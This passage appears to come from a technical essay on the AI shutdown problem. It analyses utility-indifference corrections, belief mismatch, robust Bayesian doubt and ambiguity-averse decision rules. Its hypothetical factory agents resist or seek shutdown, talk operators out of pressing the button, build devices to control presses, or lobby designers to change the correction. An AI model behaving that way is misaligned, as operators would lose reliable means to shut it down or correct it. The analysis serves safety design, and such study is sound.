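| same, with a compensatory reward, and going round has a tiny benefit | goes round it | negative |

The compensatory reward is what Carey calls a very naive reading of utility indifference. On shutdown, the agent receives the reward it would have expected to earn from the point where the human can shut it down. The faulty agent calculates this from its faulty reward function, so the compensation matches its expectations and only the tiny penalty or benefit affects its choice. Carey thinks a benefit is as realistic as a penalty, since an agent might find another use for the button's hardware or computing resources.

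The 2015 correction would give the same results in the last two cases, because it also lets the agent rank its first actions by n. An agent with the right reward function would also bypass the button for a tiny benefit, but the human would lose less because that agent wouldn't then mistake a loss of 50 for a gain. Operators need the button most when the agent is wrong, and a correction based on the same mistake does nothing to keep the button working.

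Carey also considers setting the compensation to what the agent would earn by avoiding shutdown, and updating it so that the agent stays exactly indifferent. The agent's choice is then often undefined, because several actions tie for best. Breaking ties in the human's favor would settle the choice, but the agent would then have to defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy. Carey leaves the problem open.

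### Where a mismatch comes from

Some designs rule out a mismatch between the compensation and the agent's beliefs by definition. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) defines the compensation for a change of reward or policy as the difference between two expected values, both "the agent's own valuation". Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise build their corrective reward from the agent's estimates. These definitions specify what to calculate, but a working system needs a source for the values, and the values it uses can differ from the agent's beliefs in several ways.

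The designers may calculate the correction themselves and write it into the agent. They will rely on their own beliefs about the factory, while the agent, which sees every machine every day, will form different ones. Even if the two sets of beliefs match on the first day, the correction can become outdated, just as a fixed reward does. If the agent discovers a faster way of working and its estimate rises from 10 to 16, a correction still fixed at 10 leaves the same gap of −6 as an error would, even though no one has made a mistake and the agent's new belief is true.

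A learned estimate is a less obvious source of mismatch. Many reinforcement learning systems have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the reward that will follow. *Corrigibility Transformation* uses the critic where exact values are too complex to calculate. In its design, unlike the 2015 correction, the agent can refuse any update to its goal without penalty. Its reward for each action is the critic's estimate of how well that action would go if the agent refused, plus a small bonus for not refusing. The paper argues that the critic's predictions can reasonably be read as the actor's beliefs when the two are outputs of one network, with the same information and processing.

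That seems fair for situations like those in training. It is weaker elsewhere, because the two outputs are trained on different signals and their errors may not go in the same direction. The paper describes one way they could interact badly, which is that training a critic for accuracy can lead it to steer the actor towards actions that are easy to predict. The proposed remedy is to train two critics in a zero-sum game, so that neither gains by influencing the actor's choice.

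A wrong critic can also lead this agent to interfere with its button, even though the agent has no separate forecast to compare with the critic's. Suppose walking straight to a goal is worth 10, and making a detour to disable the shutdown signal first is worth 9.5. The agent should walk straight to the goal and accept shutdown if it comes. But if the critic overrates the detour by more than 0.5, the agent makes the detour. The design can therefore tolerate this kind of error only up to the value lost by taking the detour.

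"Off-policy" reinforcement learners, which learn the value of acting well even while they follow some other policy, don't need an estimate. Armstrong notes that if the operators override such an agent's behaviour but leave its reward alone, the two valuations are equal and the compensatory reward is zero. Any error in the valuation then cancels out. A shutdown button that replaces the normal goal with a different one doesn't have this advantage.

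### Learning with the wrong models

More evidence might seem to cure all this, since two parties who learn from the same data should come to agree with each other and with the facts. That depends on the true model being among those they consider. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, examined what Bayesian learning does otherwise. Under certain conditions, the learner's belief ends up confined to a particular set of models, none of them true. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, describe the set as the closest models, which are those with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If the true probability of an outcome y is P(y) and the model's is Q(y), the divergence is

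Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)),

summed over all outcomes. It is zero for a perfect model and grows as the model gives lower probabilities to things that often happen. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a version for much richer families of models.

In the factory, suppose the agent considers only two models, a pessimistic one in which the chance of a good day is 25 percent and an optimistic one in which it is 75 percent. The true chance is 40 percent. In a typical run of 100 days, 40 are good and 60 are bad. Each bad day favours the pessimistic model by a factor of 3, and each good day favours the optimistic one by the same factor, so the full run favours the pessimistic model by 3 to the power of 20, or about 3.5 billion to one. The agent is now practically certain that an uninterrupted day is worth 9, although it is really worth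 9.6.

If the correction is updated as the agent learns, it falls to 9 along with the agent's estimate, and the gap stays at zero. If the correction stays at 10, its value when the agent gave the two models equal weight, the gap grows to 1 and the agent begins to favour a press, which gives it a reason to interfere with the button. Learning has also moved the agent's estimate further from the truth, so that it is off by 0.6 instead of 0.4.

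The "closest" model is the one that best predicts the data, but it can still be badly wrong about the value of a day. The example now includes a rare accident that makes a day worth −5,000, and the agent considers only the two wrong models below.

| Model | Chance of a good day, if no accident | Chance of an accident | Divergence from the truth | Expected value of a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truth | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 4.99 |
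| underrates accidents | 0.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0036 | 9.95 |
| overrates the machines | 0.6 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0204 | 5.39 |

The agent learns to use the model that underrates accidents, because it describes ordinary days perfectly and nearly all days are ordinary. That model's estimate of n is too high by about 5, while the rejected model's is off by 0.4. If the designers use the industry's accident records to set the correction at 4.99, its true value, the agent sees a gap of −4.96 and resists shutdown. A correction that tracks what the agent has learned would remove the incentive to resist, but accidents would still be a hundred times as likely as the agent believes.

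Learning may never settle, as in Berk's example of a learner whose belief never converges within the set of closest models. The same can happen in the factory. If the models still put the chance of a good day at one quarter and three quarters, but the true chance is one half, they are equally wrong. The odds between them are 3 to the power of the number of good days minus the number of bad days. A lead of five good days makes the agent 243 to 1 confident that n is 11, and a lead of five bad days makes it equally confident that n is 9. Chance keeps reversing the lead, so an agent with a correction fixed at 10 would alternate forever between guarding its button and hoping for a press.

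*Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) finds that when an agent considers a continuum of equally good explanations, learning favours those that rely on fewer coincidences, and on coincidences that need to hold less exactly. In Jin's example, a worker's stalled career is explained perfectly either by having no ability or by having some ability that circumstances exactly cancel. The second explanation needs two coincidences and the first only one, so the worker comes to believe they have no ability.

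This could matter for a shutdown button because explanations may match on every day so far but differ on what happens after the button is pressed. The value the agent assigns to shutdown would then depend on which explanation of the ordinary days was simpler, rather than on any evidence about shutdown.

The agent's actions also affect what it can learn. Esponda and colleagues study agents of this kind and prove that, in the long run, the agents' beliefs concentrate on models that come close to the best fit for the mix of actions taken so far. In some of their examples, neither the actions nor their long-run frequencies settle down. Suppose the factory agent wrongly believes that shutdown wrecks the machines, while the correction is calculated as if shutdown does no harm. The agent sees a negative gap and works to prevent presses. It then rarely observes a shutdown, so it rarely gets the evidence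 that would correct its belief. If the correction were calculated from the agent's own belief, the agent would have no reason to prevent a press, and the next few shutdowns could show it that the belief is wrong.

### Rare presses and small doubts

Shutdown should be rare, which makes s much harder to estimate than n. If the operators press the button on 1 percent of days, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 days will pass without a press. A small disagreement about background assumptions can then lead to a large disagreement about what happens when the button is pressed.

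Robust Bayesian analysis offers a way to measure this. Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. One standard tool is the contamination class, which Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, write as

(1 − ε)π₀ + εq.

In this formula, π₀ is the main prior and ε is the degree of doubt about it. The contaminant q, which here is a distribution and not the press probability, can be any member of a chosen class. The analyst works out how much each quantity of interest can change as q varies within that class.

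Applied to the button, let the agent's belief be 95 percent reference belief and 5 percent contaminant. The prior covers both whether a press occurs and how much each outcome is worth. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, give the contaminant's weight after an observation, which is Bayes' rule applied to the mixture. If the reference belief puts a press at 1 percent and the contaminant makes it certain, the contaminant's weight given a press is

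0.05 × 1 / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01)
= 0.05 / 0.0595,

or about 84 percent. A one-in-twenty doubt has become the agent's main account of what a press means.

Bounds that Peter Huber published in 1973 lead to the same figure. In the form that Al-Labadi and Evans state, the probability of a claim after an observation can rise as high as

(P + kR) / (1 + kR),

where P is its probability under the main prior after the observation, k is ε/(1 − ε), and R is the largest factor by which the observation favours any version of the claim. Take the claim that shutdown does serious damage, which the reference belief rules out, so P is 0. With k at 0.0526 and R at 1/0.01 = 100, the bound is 5.26/6.26, again about 84 percent.

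Suppose that under the contaminant a press happens only when the machines are in mid-cycle, and that stopping them then makes the day worth −20. Under the reference belief, shutdown is worth 0. This doubt lowers the shutdown value more when presses are rarer.

| Chance of a press under the reference belief | Contaminant's greatest weight given a press | Agent's shutdown value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | −1.9 |
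| 10% | 34% | −6.9 |
| 1% | 84% | −16.8 |
| 0.1% | 98% | −19.6 |

The continuation value is far less sensitive. Suppose a different contaminant assigns zero probability to a press and values an uninterrupted day at −10, which is also 20 below the reference estimate. Given no press, the contaminant's weight is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.99), or about 5 percent, so n falls only from 10 to 9.

With presses at 1 percent, the contaminant that predicts damage produces a gap of −16.8 if the correction is still based on the reference belief. The agent's total stake is much smaller because it still thinks a press unlikely. Its q is 0.0595, so the stake is 0.0595 × 16.8 = 1, which is also 5 percent of 20. Five percent doubt about something the agent has hardly ever seen is therefore enough that it would give up as much as 1 unit, a tenth of a day's output, to make a press all but impossible. If the correction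 also used the contaminated belief, f would rise from 10 to 26.8 and the gap would vanish.

These figures come from the worst contaminant, which a designer may have grounds for excluding. If no reasonable alternative gives a press more than a 10 percent probability, the contaminant's weight given a press is at most 0.005/(0.005 + 0.0095), or 34 percent. Sivaganesan and Berger limit their contaminants to distributions with a single peak, and any such limit can only narrow the range. But the designer must justify the limit with knowledge about presses, which is scarce for the same reason that the estimate of s is poor.

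Al-Labadi and Evans find that the inferences they study are hardly sensitive to the choice of prior when the data agree with it, but may be very sensitive when the true value lies in the prior's tails. A press with a probability of 1% under the reference belief is a mild conflict of this kind between prior and data, and the correction depends on the agent's expectations for exactly that event.

### How much tampering has to cost

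No realistic correction will match the agent's beliefs perfectly, so the practical question is how close it has to be. Compare leaving the button alone with an act of tampering that lowers n_p by c. If both actions have the same gap, tampering changes the agent's expected utility by

g × (change in q) − c.

The agent therefore has no reason to tamper if c is greater than |g| times the size of the change in q. A designer who doesn't know g can use the largest gap |g| that seems possible. If |g| is at most 6 and tampering shifts q by at most 0.4, any c above 2.4 is enough. Since q can't change by more than 1, a value of c above the largest |g| is always enough.

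As with a fixed shutdown reward, the correction must be more exact when the agent loses less utility by tampering. If the method that loses the least utility loses 0.1 and changes q by 0.5, the gap has to stay below 0.2, so a 2 percent error in an estimate of 10 already reaches that limit. A more capable agent would probably find methods that lose less utility, which would lower the limit further.

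The bound also applies to the small deliberate gap that Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest leaving to stabilise the correction. If shutdown is worth 5 and the designer subtracts only 99 percent of it, g is 0.05. That gap is harmless as long as the agent would have to give up more than 0.05 to cause a press.

Designers can add a downside to tampering as well as narrow the gap. *Corrigibility Transformation* notes that its method gives the agent no strict reason to avoid tampering that has no downside, and recommends building the update channel so that disrupting it always has at least a small one. The agent responds to the downside it expects, so a lock that would take a week to break does not deter an agent that expects to break it in a minute. Where tampering brings a benefit, as in Carey's last case, even a gap of zero offers no protection.

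The bound fails if tampering changes the gap itself. Suppose an agent values an uninterrupted day at 16, has a correction of 10 and expects a press with probability one half. If it can persuade the designers to recalculate the correction at 16, it gains 0.5 × 6 = 3 without changing the chance of a press. To cover such cases, the cost has to exceed the largest |g| times the sum of the press probabilities before and after tampering. Here that is 6 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 6, whereas the simpler bound, which uses the difference between the two probabilities, would have given zero.

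## What does an agent that plans for the worst case do about its button?

An agent that judges every option by its worst case will usually care whether anyone presses its button, even if the designers based the correction on a belief that the agent considers possible. With the correction fixed at 10, the agent seeks shutdown if the value of uninterrupted work is more ambiguous than the value of being shut down, and resists shutdown if it is less ambiguous.

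### The worst-case rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, state the worst-case rule as a formula. A chooser whose set of priors is C values an option X at

V(X) = min E_P[u(X)], over all P in C,

which is the lowest expected utility that any prior in the set gives it. The statistician Abraham Wald had already recommended a similar rule for experimenters who don't know the prior distribution.

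Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences fit this formula exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Three are ordinary requirements that the chooser can rank all options consistently, has no sudden jumps in preference, and ranks one option at least as high as another if it is at least as good in every state. The other two concern mixtures, such as letting a coin toss decide between two options.

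Certainty independence requires that an agent that prefers X to Y also prefer a mixture of X and a guaranteed amount to the same mixture of Y and that amount. Expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with anything. Gilboa and Schmeidler require it only for guaranteed amounts, because mixing in an ambiguous bet can offset the ambiguity in X or Y. In Ellsberg's one-urn example, adding a win on yellow to a bet on black removes the ambiguity from that bet, while adding it to a bet on red makes that bet ambiguous.

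Economists call this offsetting "hedging". Under uncertainty aversion, an agent that values X and Y equally must value a mixture of them at least as highly as either. In an extreme case, Ellsberg's unknown urn, a bet on red and a bet on black are each worth 0 alone, but a coin toss between the two bets is worth 50.

A button is also a mixture, giving the agent the pressed case with probability q and the unpressed case otherwise. We assume for now that the agent knows q, and that changing q doesn't change what it believes about n and s.

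### Seeking shutdown and resisting it

Suppose the factory switches to a new product. An uninterrupted day is worth 16 if the product sells and 4 if it doesn't, and the agent has no basis for choosing a particular probability, so n could be anywhere from 4 to 16. Shutdown is worth 0 either way. Under the designers' reference belief, the product has an even chance of selling, so n and the correction are both 10.

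The pressed case is now worth exactly 10 under every prior. By certainty independence, the agent can average that sure 10 with its worst-case value for the unpressed case:

(1 − q) × 4 + q × 10 = 4 + 6q.

It would pay up to 6 to move q from 0 to 1.

Now suppose instead that the product is an old one, worth exactly 10 a day, but the machines are new. Stopping them might damage them, which would make s equal to −6, or spare them some wear, which would make it 6. The reference belief puts s at 0, so the correction is again 10. The pressed case is worth between 4 and 16, and the agent's value is

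(1 − q) × 10 + q × 4 = 10 − 6q.

This agent would pay up to 6 to make sure that nobody presses the button.

The table applies these formulas to the three first actions used earlier. Influencing the operators lowers the value of an uninterrupted day by 1, and the correction stays at 10.

| First action | q | Agent with the reference belief | Agent unsure about work | Agent unsure about shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
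| carry on as usual | 0.5 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| talk the operators out of pressing | 0.1 | 9.1 | 3.7 | 8.5 |
| provoke the operators into pressing | 0.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 | 4.5 |

Neither ambiguity-averse agent is mistaken about the factory, and the reference belief sits in the middle of each agent's range. Yet the agent unsure about work behaves just like the mistaken agent that valued an uninterrupted day at 4, because its caution creates the same gap of 6 as that agent's error.

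More generally, let a be the distance from the reference value of n down to its worst value, and b the same distance for s. If any value of n can go with any value of s, the agent's value is

(10 − a) + q(a − b).

The agent therefore favours whichever case is less ambiguous. People show a similar preference. *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2002) cites an experiment by Craig Fox and Amos Tversky on 90 pedestrians in Berkeley. On average, they would pay about $41 for a pair of complementary bets on the temperature in San Francisco, but about $25 for a pair on the temperature in Istanbul. Their expectations about the weather can't explain the difference, since one bet in each pair was sure to win.

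Whether the agent leans toward or away from shutdown could change as it gains experience. A new agent with a simple, well-tested shutdown routine would probably be less sure about its work than about shutdown. After a thousand ordinary days and two shutdowns, the reverse seems more likely. If a falls from 8 to 2 while b stays at 5, the slope goes from 3 to −3, and an agent that used to seek shutdown begins to resist it, even though no one has changed its design.

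Ambiguity about q, the chance of a press, gives the agents another incentive, which is to make the operators more predictable, even if they press no more or less often on average. Suppose each agent thinks q is somewhere between 20 and 60 percent, and that any chance in that range could occur with any value of n or s. If the agent is unsure about work, it plans for 20 percent and expects 5.2. If it is unsure about shutdown, it plans for 60 percent and expects 6.4. Either agent would give up as much as 1.2 to fix the chance at 40 percent, the middle of the range.

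Uncertainty aversion can also make an agent prefer a random press to either a certain press or none, when n and s depend on the same unknown and move in opposite directions. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether raw material is scarce or plentiful. If it is scarce, an uninterrupted day is worth only 4, but shutdown saves stock worth 6. If it is plentiful, an uninterrupted day is worth 16, and shutdown lets stock spoil at a loss of 6. Adding a correction of 10 when the button is pressed makes the pressed case worth 16 under scarcity and 4 under plenty. Both cases then have a worst value of 4, so the agent is indifferent between a certain press and no press. But if a fair coin decides, the agent expects 10 whether material is scarce or plentiful, so it would give up as much as 6 in value to have its button controlled by a coin toss.

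### Hurwicz's rule

A less pessimistic agent could also consider its best case. Hurwicz's rule, which Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, describes in passing, gives a weight of α to the worst outcome and 1 − α to the best. Applied to expected utilities over a set of priors, it makes the agent unsure about work value its prospects at

α(4 + 6q) + (1 − α)(16 − 6q),

which has a slope in q of 6(2α − 1). With α at 1, this is the worst-case rule and the slope is 6. With α at 0.7 the slope is 2.4, so the agent still seeks shutdown but would pay less for it. With α at 0.3 it is −2.4, and the agent resists shutdown because it hopes for a day worth 16. For the agent unsure about shutdown, every sign is reversed. Only α = 1/2 makes either agent neutral.

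That value works because the reference belief is halfway between the extremes. If n ran from 4 to 12 and the reference value were still 10, the slope would be 8α − 2. An agent with α = 1/2 would then seek shutdown, and neutrality would require α = 1/4. A designer would have to choose α separately for each range. Even within one agent, α may not be constant, since it can vary from one prospect to another in Ghirardato and colleagues' general model.

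### The constant-difference condition

A fixed correction can still work for an ambiguity-averse agent. Under any single prior P, the agent's expected utility is

n_P + q(s_P + f − n_P).

The term with q vanishes under every prior if

n_P − s_P = f for every P in the set.

The difference between the continuation value and the shutdown value must be the same under every prior, and the correction must equal that difference. The agent's expected utility under each prior P is then n_P, which doesn't depend on q. The worst-case rule and Hurwicz's rule use only these expected utilities, so an agent that follows either rule is neutral, even if q is ambiguous.

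For example, suppose the ambiguity concerns only the price of finished goods in the warehouse, which the factory will sell whether or not it runs today. The price might add 6 to the day's value or subtract 6 from it. Then n runs from 4 to 16 and s from −6 to 6, as before, but now they rise and fall together, so their difference is always 10. The agent values its prospects at 4 for every q. However uncertain it is about how good the day will be, its valuation doesn't depend on q as long as it knows exactly how much value a shutdown would lose.

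Some agents appear neutral without meeting the condition. Suppose an uninterrupted day is worth 4 in a slump and 16 in a boom, shutdown is worth −6 in a slump and 0 in a boom, and the agent considers every probability of a slump possible. Adding a correction of 10 to shutdown makes both outcomes worth 4 in a slump. A boom is better whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent's worst-case value is 4 for every probability q of a press. Now suppose the factory receives insurance that pays 12 in a slump, with or without a press. A slump is then worth 16 and a boom 16 − 6q. The worst prior is now the one that makes a boom certain, so the agent resists shutdown because a higher q lowers its worst-case value.

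A theorem from Ghirardato and colleagues identifies the neutrality that survives such changes. They call a preference for X over Y unambiguous if it holds however the agent mixes both options with any third one. They prove that a preference is unambiguous exactly when X has at least as high an expected utility as Y under every prior. An agent that is neutral in this sense must rank the pressed and unpressed cases each at least as high as the other, so their expected utilities must be equal under every prior. The constant-difference condition is therefore exactly what neutrality requires if it has to hold whatever else the agent has at stake.

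If the condition nearly holds, the incentive to tamper is small. If n_P − s_P is within d of the correction under every prior, the bound on tampering for an agent with precise beliefs still applies, with d in place of the largest possible gap. In the two factory examples, d is 6, more than half the value of a normal day.

### Would a rational agent be ambiguity-averse?

None of this would matter if a well-designed agent assigned a single probability to every event. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008) that a rational agent would not be ambiguity-averse, and they develop the argument in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). Their main evidence is how an ambiguity-averse agent behaves when it makes several choices in a row.

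In one of their examples, a third of the balls in an urn are black and the rest are red or yellow in an unknown mix. For a fee of 3, the agent can buy a ticket that pays 10 if the ball drawn is yellow. It then learns whether the ball is yellow, and if it isn't, bets on black or red for a prize of 10.

| Plan | Worst-case value if it bets on black | Worst-case value if it bets on red |
|---|---|---|
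| no ticket | 3.33 | 0 |
| ticket | 0.33 | 3.67 |

The agent buys the ticket and plans to bet on red, since red and yellow together make up exactly two thirds of the balls. Without the ticket it would have bet on black. If it keeps to its plan, its choice between black and red depends on whether it spent 3 earlier, although the choice is otherwise identical. If it reconsiders after hearing that the ball isn't yellow, it can end up with a result worse in every state than one it could have had. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object that some ambiguity-averse agents would pay to avoid free information.

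The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that perfect rationality requires precise probabilities. In his example, an agent is offered two bets, one after the other. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't, so taking both earns $5 for certain. Suppose the agent's probability of rain ranges from 10 to 80 percent. Under the worst-case rule, the first bet is worth 0.2 × 15 − 0.8 × 10 = −5, and the second is worth 0.1 × 15 − 0.9 × 10 = −7.5. An agent that judges each bet separately rejects both and misses the certain $5.

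An agent that knows both offers are coming and evaluates them as a package takes them both, because the package has no ambiguity. This answers Elga's example but makes things harder for the designer of a shutdown button, because an agent that evaluates everything as a package is the kind that lost its neutrality when the factory was insured.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, reply that an arbitrary probability isn't rational either. In one of their examples, a health official must decide whether to give newborns a vaccine that prevents some deaths and causes others, at unknown rates. The official could make up a probability and satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but would have trouble defending the choice to bereaved parents. Gilboa and colleagues see two alternatives, following an accepted default or planning for the worst case,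 but concede that neither is perfectly rational. They conclude that some situations have no perfectly rational choice.

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi defends the odd sequences of choices as trade-offs. A theory can have any two of three features: complete freedom in how agents respond to ambiguity, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and agents that carry out their original plans. The agent with the yellow ticket gives up the second. Siniscalchi agrees that an agent that blunders into a result worse in every state is irrational, but sees no reason for a person who has thought through the other trade-offs to be embarrassed by them. That seems a fair defence of a person's considered preferences, but it helps a designer less, because an agent whose attitude to its button depends on past spending is harder to predict, whether or not it is rational.

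Nehring agrees with the critics that nobody has shown ambiguity aversion to be a rational response to ambiguity, but he thinks ambiguity is real and calls for robust choices, which don't rest on an arbitrary pick among reasonable priors. He retells Pascal's wager with many jealous gods. Following the right faith is worth 9, and following a wrong one is worth −11 if some other god exists. A secular life is worth −10 if any god exists. With m equally plausible faiths, picking one at random is worth −11 + 20/m if one of their gods exists, which is below −10 once there are more than 20 faiths. Nehring's chooser has no reason to favour one faith over another, so it settles on a secular life. Robust choices of this kind depend on all the available options, so an agent that tests as neutral between two options might not stay neutral once it has a third.

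People's considered judgements are mixed. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024) offered subjects a choice between a bet on white, with a known 49 percent chance of winning, and a bet on either green or yellow, drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of the two. Tossing a fair coin to choose between green and yellow wins half the time whatever the mix, so it beats white. Some subjects could choose to have the experimenter carry out this coin toss. Some also watched two videos about what the coin does.

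| Options | Chose white without videos | Chose white after both videos |
|---|---|---|
| no coin toss offered | 45% | 58% |
| coin toss offered | 37% | 23% |

Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that many people find ambiguity aversion appealing on reflection, because white stayed popular where the standard models of ambiguity aversion allow it and became less popular where they don't. The difference between 58 and 23 percent is too large to be chance, though they decided to test it only after seeing the data. The rise from 45 to 58 percent could be chance. The 23 percent who still chose white when they could have used the coin toss made a choice that no standard model allows.

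### What each side implies for a designer

If the critics are right, designers should give the agent a single probability and calculate the correction from it. The reply about arbitrary probabilities is then weak in the case of the button, because even an arbitrary probability leaves the agent neutral if the correction uses the same one.

An agent's choices may not reveal whether it is ambiguity-averse or has a single precise belief. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) shows that when traders can place orders that depend on the price, every choice of an ambiguity-averse trader could also have come from an expected-utility maximiser with some single belief. For example, the factory agent that pays to be shut down looks just like an agent with a precise belief that the new product will fail, and a correction of 10 is wrong for both.

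If the defenders of worst-case planning are right, an agent may have good reason to plan this way. Designers who want that caution in the rest of its work can't assume that it won't affect how the agent treats its button. They would have to limit the ambiguity to things that affect the outcome equally whether or not the button is pressed, or change the correction to suit the agent's decision rule.

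Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who criticize ambiguity aversion, still think it is a rational strategy when an opponent can manipulate the odds. They suggest that people misapply it to urns that nobody is manipulating. On that view, the factory agent has no reason to plan for the worst about the market, but it may have reason to do so about the button if a hijacker could reach it and choose the most damaging moment to press it. The agent would then be cautious only about the case where the button is pressed. With a fixed correction, that caution would also make it resist shutdown by its legitimate operators, unless it could tell them from the hijacker.

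## Can the correction be recomputed with the agent's own caution?

A designer can make some cautious agents exactly neutral by calculating the correction with the agent's own decision rule instead of a reference belief. This works if the agent first values the pressed and unpressed cases separately and then combines the two values. Many cautious agents don't work this way, and some of them would give something up to have a coin toss decide whether they shut down. The economists who developed these decision rules weren't writing about shutdown, so the button calculations below are derived from their published formulas.

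### The own-value correction

Write N for the agent's cautious value of the unpressed case, and S for its cautious value of the pressed case before any correction. The own-value correction is

f = N − S.

For an agent with a single probability distribution, this is the original correction.

Take the factory agent with the new product, whose uninterrupted day is worth between 4 and 16 and whose shutdown is worth 0. Under the worst-case rule N is 4 and S is 0, so f is 4 and the agent's value is

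(1 − q) × 4 + q × (0 + 4) = 4

for every q. With the correction fixed at 10, the same agent would have paid up to 6 to be shut down. For the agent that is unsure about shutdown, N is 10 and S is −6, so f is 16 and the agent's value is always 10. Neither agent now has a reason to spend production on influencing the operators.

The agent still chooses its first action by N, so it can still manage the news, and caution increases its incentive to do so. Suppose the agent can build an arm that presses the button whenever the new product fails to sell. The button then stays unpressed only on days when the product sells, which are worth 16. An agent that gives the product an even chance of selling raises its value from 10 to 16 by building the arm. The worst-case agent raises its value from 4 to 16, a gain twice as large.

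### When a coin toss pays

The own-value correction can fail when the same unknown affects both cases. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether electricity will be cheap or expensive. If it is cheap, an uninterrupted day is worth 16 and shutdown is worth 0. If it is expensive, an uninterrupted day is worth 4 and shutdown is worth 12, because the factory can resell the power it has already contracted for. The agent considers every probability of cheap electricity possible. N is 4 and S is 0, so f is again 4.

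| Electricity | No press | Press, with correction | Fair coin decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| expensive | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| worst case | 4 | 4 | 10 |

The agent is indifferent between a guaranteed press and no press, but it would give up as much as 6 to have a coin decide. The coin hedges against the price of electricity. In 1961, Howard Raiffa pointed out the value of such a toss for bets on urns, as Greinecker and Kuzmics recount. The factory that was unsure about its raw material had the same problem, with a correction of 10 computed from the reference belief. Its own-value correction is also 10, so recomputing the correction that way would have changed nothing.

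The agent also has an incentive to influence the operators. If they press the button one day in ten, the agent's value is 5.2. It can raise this to 9 by giving up 1 unit of production to provoke them until they press five days in ten. If they press nine days in ten, it gains just as much by calming them down.

No other constant correction solves this. With f at −8, shutdown and work are equally good when electricity is expensive, so the agent's value stays at 4 as q rises from 0 to one half. When q is above one half, cheap electricity becomes the worst case, and the agent's value falls to −8 at q = 1.

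The coin's value also depends on when the agent thinks the toss happens. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey show in *Randomization and dynamic consistency* that an agent whose plans and later preferences agree will be indifferent to a toss that comes before the ambiguity resolves, but may strictly prefer some tosses that come afterwards. An operator usually presses the button before anyone knows how the day would have gone. Once the coin has landed, the agent faces either the pressed or the unpressed case, each worth 4, so an agent that reasons backwards from that moment sees no benefit in the toss.

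Bade (2016) describes agents that don't reason this way. They carry out their fixed plans but not all of their randomised ones, because learning the result of an independent coin toss doesn't change their preferences. If the coin spared a factory agent like this, the agent would value its position at 4 and could want to toss again.

### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, show how to build backwards reasoning into the set of priors itself. For the shutdown button, a set is rectangular if every press probability in it can go with every belief about the pressed case and every belief about the unpressed case. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, write such a set as

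M = {αμ₁ + (1 − α)μ₂}.

Here α is any press probability in the allowed range, μ₁ is any allowed belief given a press, and μ₂ is any allowed belief given no press.

Because the three choices are independent, the worst-case rule can minimise over each of them separately. The agent's value is the lowest value of

α(S + f) + (1 − α)N

over the allowed range of α. The own-value correction makes S + f equal to N, so the agent's value is N whatever α is. The agent is neutral even if the press probability is ambiguous, and it no longer gains by making the operators more predictable.

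The set of priors in the electricity example isn't rectangular, because each prior gives cheap electricity the same probability whether or not someone presses the button. Epstein and Schneider show that every set has a smallest rectangular set containing it. In this example, the larger set includes a prior on which electricity is expensive if nobody presses the button and cheap if somebody does. Both cases are then worth 4, so a coin toss between them is also worth 4 and the agent has nothing to gain from it. Epstein and Schneider call the conditionals borrowed to build such a prior "foreign", because they come from a different prior than the one that supplies the press probability.

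The rectangular set makes the agent more pessimistic. Suppose the operators will toss a fair coin to decide on shutdown, and someone offers to lease the factory for the day for 5, payable whether or not the operators press the button. Before any correction, running the factory is worth 8 on average at either electricity price. An agent with the original set values running the factory at 10, including the correction, and turns down the lease. An agent with the rectangular set values it at 4 and accepts, giving up 3 units of real value because it plans for the coin toss and the electricity price to coincide.

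Epstein and Schneider find a similar problem in Ellsberg's one-urn example, where the agent knows that the chance of red is 1/3 but not how the rest is divided between blue and green. They let the chance of blue range from 1/6 to 1/2, and suppose that the agent first learns whether the ball is green. By their formula, the smallest rectangular set for this order of events lets the chance of red range from 1/5 to 5/9. The worst-case chance of winning a bet on "blue or green" therefore falls from 2/3 to 4/9. A bet on "red or green" has a worst-case chance of 1/2, so the agent now prefers this more ambiguous bet. Epstein and Schneider conclude that ambiguity makes consistency over time problematic in some settings.

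They also defend the larger set. The set of priors an agent uses to choose can differ from the set of probability laws it considers possible, because the priors can also reflect reasoning such as backward induction. The factory agent can therefore value its options with the larger set without believing that a coin affects electricity prices. This makes the design easier to justify, but the agent still accepts the bad lease.

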